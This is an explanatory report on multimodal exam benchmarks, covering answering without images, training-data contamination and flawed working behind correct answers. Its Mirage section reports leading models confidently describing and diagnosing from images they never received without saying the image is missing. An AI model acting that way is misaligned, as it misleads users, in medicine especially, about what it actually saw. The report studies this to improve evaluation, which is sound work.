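Yue, Zheng and colleagues, who made MMMU-Pro, give two examples from MMMU. One asks which group, represented by a figure in a cartoon, most strongly supported the Grange. Llama 3 70B, a text-only model from Meta, identified the Grange as an American farmers' organisation and chose "Western farmers". The other asks for the five stages of a bacteriophage infection, labelled A to E in a figure. Llama wrote that it couldn't see the image, then picked the option that lists the stages in the order they happen. This was correct because the labels follow that order. If the labels had been jumbled,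 the question would have required the image.

### How far blind models get

Models score well above chance on MMMU even without the images. *MMGist* (2026), which introduces a newer multimodal benchmark, gave models only the text of existing benchmark questions and sampled eight answers to each. Accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU, where random guessing would score about 22%, and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams.

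Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, ran eight open-weight models on nine benchmarks with and without images. On MMMU, the models averaged 46.5% with the image and 42.7% without it. Without images, the same models fell from 78.6% to 9.5% on CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a photograph, so they do use images when the text alone is not enough.

The 3.8-point gap on MMMU probably understates how much images contribute. InternVL3.5-30B scored only 45.3% with images in this test, but Mukherjee and Ghosh list it at 75.6% on MMMU. Something in the setup seems to have kept it from using the images well. All three InternVL3.5 models did better without the image.

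Benchmark builders can design questions that models rarely answer correctly without the images. Models given only the questions averaged about 5% in *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), and six open models scored between 1% and 10% in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the question format must account for part of the difference between these scores and those on multiple-choice benchmarks.

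### MMMU-Pro's three steps

Yue, Zheng and colleagues built MMMU-Pro in 2024 to remove the questions that models could answer without the image and to make guessing harder on the rest.

To build MMMU-Pro, researchers first gave MMMU's questions, without images, to four text-only models: Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, Yi-1.5 34B and Mixtral 8×22B. The models had to answer even if they responded that the image was necessary. Each model answered every question ten times, and a question counted as answerable by that model if more than five of its answers were correct. The researchers removed every question that at least three of the four models could answer, then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 per subject.

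This rule removes questions that text-only models answer reliably, but it keeps many that they answer less reliably but still better than chance. Suppose a model can rule out two of the four options and guesses at random between the other two. It will be right more than five times out of ten in about 38% of cases. If all four models do this and every attempt is independent, the rule removes the question only about 15% of the time.

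The next step was to raise the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o generated new wrong options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the results twice. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions with no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730. Some questions still have fewer than ten options, so random guessing would get 12.8% right instead of 10%.

In the last step, annotators displayed each question on a screen, with varied fonts and backgrounds, and took a photo or screenshot of it. The model receives only this image. The MMMU-Pro score is the average of a model's scores on the ten-option version and the image-only version.

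The table shows how three models from 2024 did at each stage.

| Version of the test | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | VILA-1.5-40B (%) | Random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 69.1 | 68.3 | 51.9 | 22.1 |
| After filtering, four options | 64.7 | 63.7 | 46.8 | 24.9 |
| After filtering, ten options | 54.0 | 55.0 | 35.9 | 12.8 |
| Whole question in an image | 49.7 | 48.0 | 14.1 | 12.4 |

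Every model tested scored lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU, with drops ranging from 16.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26.9 points for VILA.

Shortcuts explain only part of the drop. Filtering lowered GPT-4o's score by just 4.4 points. Raising the number of options lowered it by 10.7, but more than half of that loss is expected because lucky guesses become rarer. If GPT-4o solved 53% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest, it would score 64.7% with four options and about 59% with ten. It seems to have lost the other 5 points because some of the new wrong options misled it. VILA's large drop comes mostly from the image-only version, where it scored close to chance, probably because it struggled to read or follow questions in that format.

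The best scores on MMMU-Pro are now close to 90%. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. Vals AI lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.64%, but it uses the version with four options and separate text, so its scores reflect only the filtering step. They should be compared with GPT-4o's 64.7% in the table, not with GPT-4o's overall MMMU-Pro score of about 52%.

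Yue, Zheng and colleagues warned that subtle statistical shortcuts might remain in MMMU-Pro. Later tests of stronger models without the images show that many did.

### The mirage study

In March 2026, a team at Stanford University reported that leading models often answer questions about images they have not been given. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them to models without the images. On average, the models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered more than 60% of the time without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing doubt. With the extra instructions common in benchmark runs, most did so 90 to 100% of the time.

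Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes an image that doesn't exist and reasons from that description. The reasoning reads just like reasoning about a real image, so a fluent account of a picture is poor evidence that the model used it. A model may also give a confident answer about a picture that failed to upload. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses based on missing medical images, its answers leaned towards serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma.

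They then tested how far blind answers could go on benchmarks. They ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six of them: MMMU-Pro, two sets of questions about videos, and three medical or biological sets. The prompt was the same with and without images, so in the blind run it still told the model to rely on the image provided. For each model and benchmark, they calculated a mirage score:

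mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

After Asadi and colleagues removed the images from three of the benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three when they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they didn't. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this instruction in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two, a split that is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a model that behaves as if it had the image uses patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. The instruction might instead make the model more hesitant or less thorough. The researchers tested only one model and one wording, so the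 reason remains unclear.

A blind run may count too few questions as answerable without the image if its prompt says the image is missing. This could be one reason MMMU-Pro's filter let so many of these questions through, since its text-only models also had to answer when they responded that they couldn't. Another is that the models of 2024 knew less.

### Subtracting chance

The mirage score, a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, exaggerates what the model can do without images because it counts lucky guesses as retained ability. A model that scores 80% with images and 56% without has a mirage score of 70%. With four options, random guessing earns 25%, and subtracting that from both scores leaves 55 points with images and 31 without, a ratio of about 56%. With ten options, guessing earns 10%, so the same scores give a ratio of 46/70, or about 66%.

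Of the six benchmarks, the correction matters most on VQA-Rad, which consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. Random guessing would get half of them right. If a model scored 75% with the scans, guessing alone would give it a mirage score of 67%.

Asadi and colleagues publish enough figures to make the correction for three models on MMMU-Pro, which they ran with four options per question, so the chance level is about 25%.

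| Model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Mirage score (%) | After subtracting chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |

After correcting for guessing, the study's claim that a model's blind accuracy always exceeded its gain from images no longer holds in every case. Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.6% blind and gained 36.4 points from the images, but guessing would earn about 25 of the blind points, leaving only about 20. The claim also fails for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, though it still holds for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

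Questions that can be answered without the image are still a serious problem for MMMU-Pro, even though its builders removed those that text-only models could reliably answer. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions correctly without images, while random guessing would get about 431.

Mirage scores also fall as models become more accurate with images, even if their accuracy without them stays the same. Gemini 3 Pro's low score reflects its high accuracy with images as well as its somewhat lower accuracy without them.

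### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for comparing models on questions that need the image. They test every candidate model without the images, remove each question that any model answered correctly, and then score all the models, with images, on the remaining questions.

On MMMU-Pro, B-Clean kept 428 of the 1,730 questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 72.8% and GPT-5.1's from 76.0% to 67.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed, at 68.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore overtook GPT-5.1, but its 1.1-point lead amounts to about five questions.

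The method removes many good questions by accident. Suppose every question needed the image and three models guessed at random among four options. If their guesses were independent, at least one model would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, of the questions, and B-Clean would discard all of those. So the removal of 75% of MMMU-Pro doesn't mean that 75% of its questions are answerable without the image. Asadi and colleagues say that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily reflect poor questions, and that the scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

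The questions left after cleaning are also unusual, because every model answered them incorrectly without the image. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, below the 20% expected from random guessing. This suggests that GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer when it had the image, perhaps because it couldn't interpret the image well enough to correct its answer.

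Repeating the blind run would reduce the number of good questions removed by accident. A model that guesses at random among four options answers correctly on three independent attempts in a row less than 2% of the time, so a rule that removes only questions answered correctly every time would keep most of the good ones.

### Which clues models use: MedQA-MM

A blind run shows that models can answer questions without the image, but not how they do it. To distinguish the ways they might do this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, gave models different parts of 7,706 medical multiple-choice questions. The questions come from six collections, including MMMU's health and medicine questions, the AMBOSS question bank, and image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. Only some are exam questions.

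These are the average scores of a panel of 13 configurations of open models:

| What the models received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 29.7 |
| Image and options | 43.8 |
| Question text and options | 54.0 |
| Image, question text and options | 62.6 |

The chance level is 17% for AMBOSS, 20% for MedThinkVQA and 25% for JAMA, so models got some help from the options alone. The question text helped much more, probably because clinical questions describe the patient's symptoms and history, which often point to a diagnosis. Adding the image raised scores by 14 points for models that had only the options, but by about 9 points for models that also had the text, so some of what the image shows must overlap with what the text suggests.

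Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested particular clues by editing the answer options. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. They had GPT-5.4 remove this difference without changing the correct answer or the medical point of the question, and ran models on both versions 20 times. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average. It fell by 4.8 points when they removed clues about location or direction that only the correct option had, and by 3.5 points when they reworded implausible options containing words such as "always" or "never".

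An edit can also make a question harder in a legitimate way, for example by replacing an implausible wrong option with a plausible one. The researchers therefore checked which options the models chose. After the edits for length, models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. This fits a preference for long, specific options, but it would also happen if the edits had made those options more convincing. In a sample of 150 edited questions, human reviewers judged 142 medically valid.

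Some images contain clues to the answer, which testing a model without the images can't detect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found 65 questions in which text printed in the image could reveal the answer or narrow it down. Arrows and circles were far more common than such text, but they may be a legitimate part of a question.

The team then built MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. Accuracy was 5.2% with text only, 12.3% with options only and 26.6% with all inputs. The text-only score is far below chance, which suggests that the selection, like B-Clean's, favoured questions on which models' first guesses are wrong.

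Selecting questions that models fail without the image also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because models rarely get those "right" without it. When the researchers sorted 70 errors by main cause, the largest group, 29 cases, came from faults in the question or its data. They advise benchmark builders to publish scores for all four kinds of input and to describe their question sets as having fewer shortcuts rather than none.

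### What a blind success shows

If a model can answer a question correctly without the image, the question can't be used to distinguish models that use the image from models that don't. The model may still use the image when it has one, just as a history student who knows what the Grange was can still look at the cartoon. Asadi and colleagues make the same point, and don't claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid.

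There is good evidence that models do use the images. GPT-5.1 scored 28 points higher on MMMU-Pro with the images than without them, and a score near 50% without images can't account for the scores of about 90% that the best models now get. Patient Safety Learning's *The illusion of readiness* (2025), a summary of stress tests on medical benchmarks, reports that accuracy dropped from 83% to 52% when researchers swapped the images. A model that ignored the images would not have been affected, though the summary treats the drop as a sign of fragility.

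Models may still use images only roughly. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on three sets of questions about images. With no image, all of them fell to near chance, but covering much of the image in black or mixing it with noise lowered their scores surprisingly little. On POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in a photograph, two of the models scored about 3% lower when 75% of the pieces into which they divide an image were deleted. Exam questions often depend on finer detail, such as whether a resistor in a circuit diagram is 4 or 5 kilo-ohms, so these results may not carry over to exam benchmarks.

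### Matching blind and sighted results by chance

A question that gets the same result with and without its image may still need the image, because chance alone produces many such matches. If a model gets 60% right with images and 25% right by guessing blind, it will be right both times on about 15% of the questions and wrong both times on about 30%. So about 45% of the questions will have the same result both times, even if every question needs the image.

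Degtiarev and colleagues audited MMStar, a benchmark whose questions are meant to require the image. They ran three models with and without the images. On 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was the same in both runs.

They used a permutation test to estimate how many matches to expect by chance. They left the results with images in place and shuffled the blind results among the questions, applying the same shuffle to all three models. This keeps each model's blind score, and the tendency of the models to be right or wrong together, but breaks the link between a question's results with and without the image. They then counted the matches again and repeated the process 999 times. The average was 17.0%, and no shuffle reached the observed 20.2%. The probability of an excess this large by chance is therefore about 1 in 1,000, but the excess is only 3.2 points, or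 about 48 questions.

Even a real match doesn't always mean that a question can be answered without the image. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of the 303, possibly because the questions were too hard for them. All three were right without the image on only 26. The excess was largest in mathematics and in science and technology, where knowledge could plausibly replace the picture, and absent in coarse perception.

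The audit used only three models, none among the strongest. One of them, GPT-5 nano, gave unreadable responses 67.5% of the time without the image, compared with 10.3% with it. Excluding GPT-5 nano raises the share of matching questions to 34.4% and the excess to 7.7 points. A blind score therefore depends partly on how often a model guesses, and a stronger model that always answers might solve more of MMStar without the image.

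### Is using knowledge cheating?

Models sometimes answer correctly without the image by using the knowledge that the exam is meant to test. A doctor who can name the likely diagnosis from a patient's history before looking at the scan is showing expertise, and a candidate in a real exam gets marks for doing the same. Many examiners did not intend the image to be essential.

Whether these questions are a problem depends on what the score is meant to show. If it is used as evidence that a model knows medicine, recognising a disease from symptoms described in the text is a legitimate way to earn marks. Those marks are not evidence that the model can interpret X-rays, however much knowledge they required. Marks earned by choosing the longest option support neither claim.

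Reporting the blind score and the chance level beside the ordinary score would at least show how much of that score a model could have reached without the image.

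## Exam questions and answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can answer from memory, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would do on new questions. A model that answers a question correctly without seeing its image may be using knowledge of the subject, but the question may also have been in its training data.

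Exam questions are especially likely to end up in training data because examiners and teachers publish them for students. The organisers of India's JEE Advanced keep past papers in an online archive. Coaching institutes, including those whose answers Mukherjee and Ghosh used in building the key for mmJEE-Eval, publish detailed solutions every year and leave them on their websites for later students. A company that collects web pages to train a model can easily collect these solutions too, so the model may have been trained on the 2021 paper, with full working, years before anyone turned it into a benchmark.

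### Exams, benchmark files and variants

Training data can include an exam's questions and answers without including the benchmark's own files. A developer who deletes every copy of mmJEE-Eval from the training data still leaves the coaching institutes' solutions in it. The benchmark files are probably more damaging than those solutions, because each record puts the question, options and answer together, often in the test's format.

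Training data can also contain close variants of a question. Many textbooks contain circuits like the one in MMMU's transistor question, with different values. A model that learned the method from such exercises, as students do, deserves its mark. If the supply were 12 V instead of 10 V, that model would answer 5.75, while a model that had only memorised the MMMU question might still answer 3.75.

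Benchmark questions keep spreading after publication. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced some of the copies they found online to quizzes and newer benchmarks that reused the questions, and others to blogs and papers that quoted them as examples.

### The release of MMMU's test answers

MMMU's test set contains 10,500 questions, most of the benchmark. The maintainers published these questions but kept the answers private, and from December 2023 research teams had to send their models' responses to a server for scoring. According to the MMMU repository, the maintainers released the answers and explanations on 12 February 2026 so that anyone could score models locally.

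Any model whose training data extends past the release of the full answer key may have seen it. The release matters less for most published comparisons because they use the validation set, whose answers were already public.

The release of MMMU's test answers weakens a useful check on whether a model was trained on the benchmark. When only the validation answers were public, a model trained on them could be expected to score noticeably higher on the validation set than on the test set. GPT-4V, which came out before MMMU, scored only about a point higher on the validation set, so the two sets are about equally hard. For newer models, similar scores on the two sets no longer suggest that the validation answers stayed out of training, because a model could have been trained on both sets of answers.

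### Searching the training text

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data. Companies rarely publish theirs, so researchers search public collections of web text that probably overlap with it.

Xu, Liu and colleagues built an index of 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for questions from 24 text benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word. They labelled a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared somewhere in the text, and "suspicious" if 20 to 80% did.

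In DCLM-baseline, a filtered text collection that ends in 2022, 27.7% of sampled MMLU questions matched text in the collection, as did 3.1% of those from AGIEval, a benchmark built from exams. A language model judged that 82.6% of the matching questions in this collection appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's format. A web crawl from January 2025 already contained three of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

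A match shows that a question was available online, but not that a particular model trained on it. A failed search is even weaker evidence, because small differences can prevent a copy from matching. Suppose a 200-character question has 26 pieces, and the online copy has one wrong character in the middle. About eight pieces would fail to match, leaving 69% matched, so the question would count only as suspicious. A translation or a scanned page would probably not match at all. For multimodal exams, a text search also misses the figures, and many questions are so short and generic that they could match unrelated pages.

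### Held-out years

A held-out year is one whose exam took place after a model's training data was collected. The model can't have seen that paper, so a lower score on it than on older papers may be a sign of contamination. Mukherjee and Ghosh compared scores on JEE papers from 2019 to 2024 with scores on the 2025 paper, which candidates sat that May.

| Model | 2019–2024 papers (%) | 2025 paper (%) | Change (points) |
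|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.8 | 79.5 | −5.3 |
| o3 | 77.4 | 72.7 | −4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7 | 77.4 | −4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.0 | 43.8 | −8.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.5 | 30.6 | +1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 10.6 | 12.4 | +1.7 |

Mukherjee and Ghosh conclude that any effect of contamination is modest. They also suggest that the leading closed models memorised more than the open ones, but the table is poor evidence for that. The score of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, fell the most. The weakest models scored close to chance on the old papers, so their scores could not fall much on the new one.

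The 2025 set is also small. Its 190 items include each question in both English and Hindi, so there are only about 95 different questions. GPT-5 got the same result in both languages on about 89% of them, so the second version adds little information. A score near 80% on 95 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, and GPT-5's drop of 5.3 points could therefore come from which questions happened to be on the exam. Several strong models dropped together, but that doesn't rule out this explanation because they all faced the same questions.

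The 2025 paper may have been harder. Scores can differ a lot between years even without contamination. GPT-5 scored nearly 8 points lower in mathematics on the 2026 papers that Wang and colleagues used than on their 2025 questions, even though its training data ends in September 2024, before either year's exams.

### Correcting for a harder paper

Candidates' average marks can help separate difficulty from contamination, because nearly all candidates see each paper for the first time. In an invented example, a model scores 85% on past papers and 79% on a new one, while candidates average 52% on the past papers and 48% on the new one.

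The simplest correction is to subtract the candidates' 4-point fall from the model's, which leaves 2 points unexplained. But a change in difficulty usually moves a score near 50% more than a score near 85%, so this correction is probably too large.

Working with odds allows for this. The candidates' odds of earning a mark fell from 52/48 to 48/52, a factor of 0.85. The model's odds on the past papers were 85/15, or 5.67. Multiplying by 0.85 gives 4.83, or a score of about 83%. The model scored 79%, so about 4 points remain unexplained.

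Both corrections assume that the new paper was harder for the model by the same amount as it was for people. This may not hold if, for example, the new paper had more complicated diagrams. Candidates can also be stronger in one year than in another. The remaining 2 to 4 points would still need a margin of error.

For JEE Advanced, Mukherjee and Ghosh report the 2025 qualifying cutoff, 74 marks out of 360, but not the average marks for each year. The cutoff is a poor substitute for those averages because it can also depend on how many candidates the institutes want to admit.

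### Removing or altering the image

Some researchers test for contamination by removing the images. *PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) collects 122 questions with images from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds run by the OECD. The questions come from public tests from 2012 or earlier, so they had been online for over a decade. Removing the images lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B across six languages from 60.0% to 34.8%, and that of Qwen2-VL-7B from 56.6% to 35.3%.

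Haller and colleagues argue that a model trained on these questions would have done about as well without the images, and conclude that the two models had not seen the questions. But this test rules out only widespread recall triggered by the text. A model may have learned to connect the answer with the image, or with the image and text together, in which case removing the image removes the cue. This is a particular concern for PISA-Bench because GPT-4o reworded the questions where necessary but the images stayed the same, so a contaminated model may be most likely to recognise the images. A model that had memorised only a few of the questions would also score much lower without the images.

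In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this method on models they had deliberately contaminated. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, on questions and answers from MMStar for one to three complete passes. They tested it on the same questions with the original image, with no image, and with an altered image that made a different option correct.

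| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original image (%) | No image (%) | Altered image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on MMStar | 37.8 | 19.4 | 69.3 |
| After one pass | 41.8 | 19.8 | 33.3 |
| After two passes | 48.9 | 26.9 | 37.4 |
| After three passes | 50.7 | 8.7 | 37.0 |

After three passes, the model's score had risen by 13 points with images but fallen by more than 10 without them. The most contaminated version would therefore have looked the cleanest on the missing-image test.

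Contamination was much easier to detect with the altered images. GPT-4o described a version of each picture in which another option was right, and an image generator redrew the picture to match. In one example, a speed-limit sign changes so that the answer is 45 instead of 35. The uncontaminated model did far better on the altered questions than on the originals, so the altered ones were easier, but every contaminated version did worse on them.

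This experiment is easier than the real problem because Park and colleagues trained the models on the entire set of questions, whereas a commercial model may have seen an exam question once or twice among trillions of words. The image generator also had trouble with text and complex geometry, which are common in exam figures.

*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024), an earlier audit of twelve models, used other checks, including shuffling the answer options. Park and colleagues found these checks unreliable when they tried them on their contaminated models.

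### Letting a model write on

Evidence of a leak is much stronger when a model recites a question that isn't in its input. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models, which can continue a text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another benchmark question as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any answer options and the correct answer, and none of this was in the input.

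Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, while the other three models reproduced none of it. In one run, the model gave its answer and then wrote 15 more questions, 14 of which matched the benchmark's completely and in the order of its file. That order is good evidence that the model trained on the file itself.

The shares were much smaller for AGIEval's 3,852 English-language exam questions:

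| Base model | AGIEval questions reproduced (%) | Original score (%) | Score with no credit for leaked questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 3.8 | 79.4 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.9 | 77.2 | 75.2 |
| Hy3-preview | 1.6 | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.9 | 73.7 | 72.9 |

These figures are minimums, because a model may have memorized a question without writing it out, and any difference in wording rules out a match. Qin and colleagues point out that finding no matches doesn't show that the training data was clean. The AGIEval matches alone don't indicate whether the models learned the questions from the benchmark's files or from exam papers with the same wording.

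False matches are also possible. All four models appeared to reproduce 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, a benchmark made of pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model that sees one sentence can often write the other, so Qin and colleagues don't treat these matches as leaks. Exams that reuse a template with small changes could also produce false matches.

Asking models to recite benchmark problems can also reveal contamination that a search of web crawls misses. Xu, Liu and colleagues found at most one of HumanEval's 164 programming problems in any of the collections they searched, but ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of the problems and Xiaomi's MiMo 73.8%. These models may have learned the problems from sources outside the web crawls, or from copies with slightly different text.

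Few outsiders can run this test on the leading closed models because it requires access to the base model. The test is also designed for text, so researchers cannot use it to check whether a model has memorised a circuit diagram unless the model can draw one.

### Statistical tests

Researchers also use statistical tests to look for subtler signs that a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) applied four such tests to small open models. The benchmarks they used contain questions about medical images, and most are not exams, but the tests would work the same way on exam questions.

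One test for whether a model was trained on a benchmark uses the order of the questions. A model that was not trained on the benchmark should not assign the published order a higher probability than a random one. Xu, Wu and Ryu compared the published order of each benchmark with 10,000 random orders. For SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned the published order a probability that only about 5 in 10,000 random orders would match. The effect disappeared when they replaced the published order with an arbitrary one.

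They also ran the tests on BLIP-2, an older, non-medical model that is very unlikely to have trained on these benchmarks. BLIP-2 showed no preference for SLAKE's order, which makes contamination a more likely explanation for Qwen's preference. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, both BLIP-2 and a newer model favoured the published order, probably because the file groups questions about the same slide, which makes each question easier to predict from the one before. An exam benchmark that keeps several questions about one diagram together could produce the same false sign of contamination.

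Two other tests failed this comparison. One looks for questions in which a model assigns unusually high probabilities even to the least predictable words, and the other checks whether the same questions score as unusually familiar across different models. Both flagged BLIP-2 about as strongly as the medical models, so Xu, Wu and Ryu advise against using either alone.

The remaining test compares images. For 19.8% of the SLAKE images, the researchers found an extremely similar picture in a collection of 1.85 million figures from medical papers, although a stricter comparison reduced this to 4.2%. They checked the 20 images flagged by the strictest criterion and found that the matches showed the same kind of scan from the same angle but of different patients, with at most one possible duplicate. Exam diagrams are likely to produce similar false matches, since drawings of a block on a slope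 look much alike.

A quiz can test a model's familiarity with exam questions without access to its probabilities. For *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), which uses questions from a Polish medical exam, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote reworded versions of each question, and the models under test had to pick out the original. The results suggested negligible contamination. However, the quiz covered only the text. Its instructions also normally name a well-known dataset that the model may remember, but this dataset was new and not well known.

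### What the remedies cost

Newly set exam papers are the best protection against a model having seen the exam in training. LiveK12Bench uses 2026 papers for this reason, but for each new batch, educators must write answers and people must check the converted questions. The protection is also temporary, because the dataset is public and later models can train on it. A new paper may still include questions that a teacher adapted from an older one, and removing duplicates within the set doesn't catch these. Scores from successive batches may not be comparable, since their difficulty can vary.

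Automation makes updates far cheaper. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds recent images online and writes questions about them to replace an older, general-purpose set. An update costs about $30 and takes one to two hours. In a manual check, 96.06% of the answers were correct, so about 230 of the 5,900 questions probably have wrong answers, enough to make the order of the top models unclear. Six models' average scores on the old and new sets had a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation for individual tasks was only 0.52. The questions also lack what makes exams useful for comparison, because no examining body set them and no candidates have answered them.

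Withholding answers takes less effort than writing new questions, but someone has to run a scoring server. MMMU's maintainers relied on one for more than two years. During that time, outsiders couldn't check the test answers for mistakes, and teams couldn't easily study which questions their models got wrong. Withholding answers also protects only the benchmark's own answer file. Anyone could still work out the answers from the public questions, and some answers were already in the textbooks and course materials that the questions came from.

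Altered questions make a memorised answer useless, and they also help to test a model's reasoning. However, researchers have to check them and discard some. Park and colleagues kept only 478 of MMStar's 1,500 questions after removing those whose new images didn't give a clear answer. There is also no record of how candidates did on an altered exam question, so researchers can't confidently apply the exam's pass mark to the new set.

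Qin and colleagues propose an easier remedy, which is to mark every leaked question as wrong and leave the total number of questions unchanged. This reduced ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last among the four models. On AGIEval, its lead over DeepSeek shrank from 2.2 points to 0.4.

This adjustment assumes that a model would have failed every leaked question, which is harsh because it could have solved some of them without having seen them. Dropping the leaked questions from the total is more lenient, since it assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. On AGIEval, ERNIE would then score about 78.6% and DeepSeek about 76.7%, a lead of nearly 2 points. The fairest figure is probably somewhere between the two methods. Neither method can correct for undetected leaks, so developers whose models are hard to test for leaks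 would lose fewer points than those who publish their base models.

Publishing the date on which a model's training data ends would take developers almost no effort, and would let anyone choose exam papers that the model can't have trained on. Mukherjee and Ghosh could not find that date for two of the 17 models they tested. Evaluators would also have to switch off web search, because the model could otherwise look up the official solutions.

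## Whether correct answers rest on sound reasoning

A model can reach the right answer by luck or through mistakes that cancel out, even on a question it has never seen. An exam score measures reasoning only to the extent that reasoning produced the right answers, so researchers need a testable definition of reasoning.

Here, reasoning means reaching an answer by valid steps from the information in the question and figure, and reaching the same answer when irrelevant details change. On MMMU's transistor question, a model that reasons should still answer 3.75 if someone redraws the circuit in blue or rewords the question. If someone changes the 4 kilo-ohms to 5, it should answer 5.

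Researchers can test a model's reasoning by reading its working to see whether each step follows, or by altering the question to see whether the model answers the new version correctly.

### Right answers with faulty working

Wang and colleagues selected part of LiveK12Bench, their set of recent Chinese exam questions, to look for right answers that models had reached badly. This Rigorous Process Set contains questions that cover several topics and are open to lucky guesses. A panel of language models looked for three types of error in the working:

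- misread conditions, where the model gets the given data, the figure or a relevant theorem wrong
- unsupported assumptions, where it adds a condition that the question doesn't contain
- invalid deductions, where a step doesn't follow from the ones before it.

GPT-5's response to one chemistry question contains two of these errors. The question asks which of four ionic equations is correct. GPT-5 rejected one option for omitting a coefficient of 2, although the option includes it. It rejected the correct option partly on the grounds that the electric charges didn't balance, but both sides add up to zero. Here the faulty reasoning led to a wrong answer, but often the answer was correct despite such errors.

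The outcome score in the table is the percentage of marks earned for correct parts. The process score is lower if the working behind those parts contains errors.

| Model | Fully correct (%) | Outcome score | Process score | Misread conditions | Unsupported assumptions | Invalid deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1 | 89.0 | 68.7 | 36 | 7 | 11 |
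| GPT-5 | 73.9 | 83.0 | 56.0 | 61 | 13 | 30 |

Models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in the quality of their working. Qwen3-VL-32B got 85.6% of the questions fully right, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6, but its process score was 16 points lower.

The error counts include errors in wrong answers, so they don't show how many right answers had faulty working. Wang and colleagues describe the set as having 200 questions, but the published accuracies fit 222. On that total, GPT-5 got 164 right and 58 wrong. If each wrong answer contained at least one of GPT-5's 104 errors, at most 46 errors were in right answers, so at most 46 right answers (28%) had faulty working. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro gives at most nine of 197 right answers, or about 5%.

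That 5% is hard to reconcile with the 14-point gap between Gemini's outcome score and its lower process score, because only errors in answers that earned marks can widen this gap. The panel may have found no fault in many of Gemini's wrong answers, or the researchers may have calculated the scores and the counts differently. GPT-5 clearly got some questions right with bad working, but its 27-point gap doesn't mean that 27% of its answers were right by luck.

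### How far to trust written working

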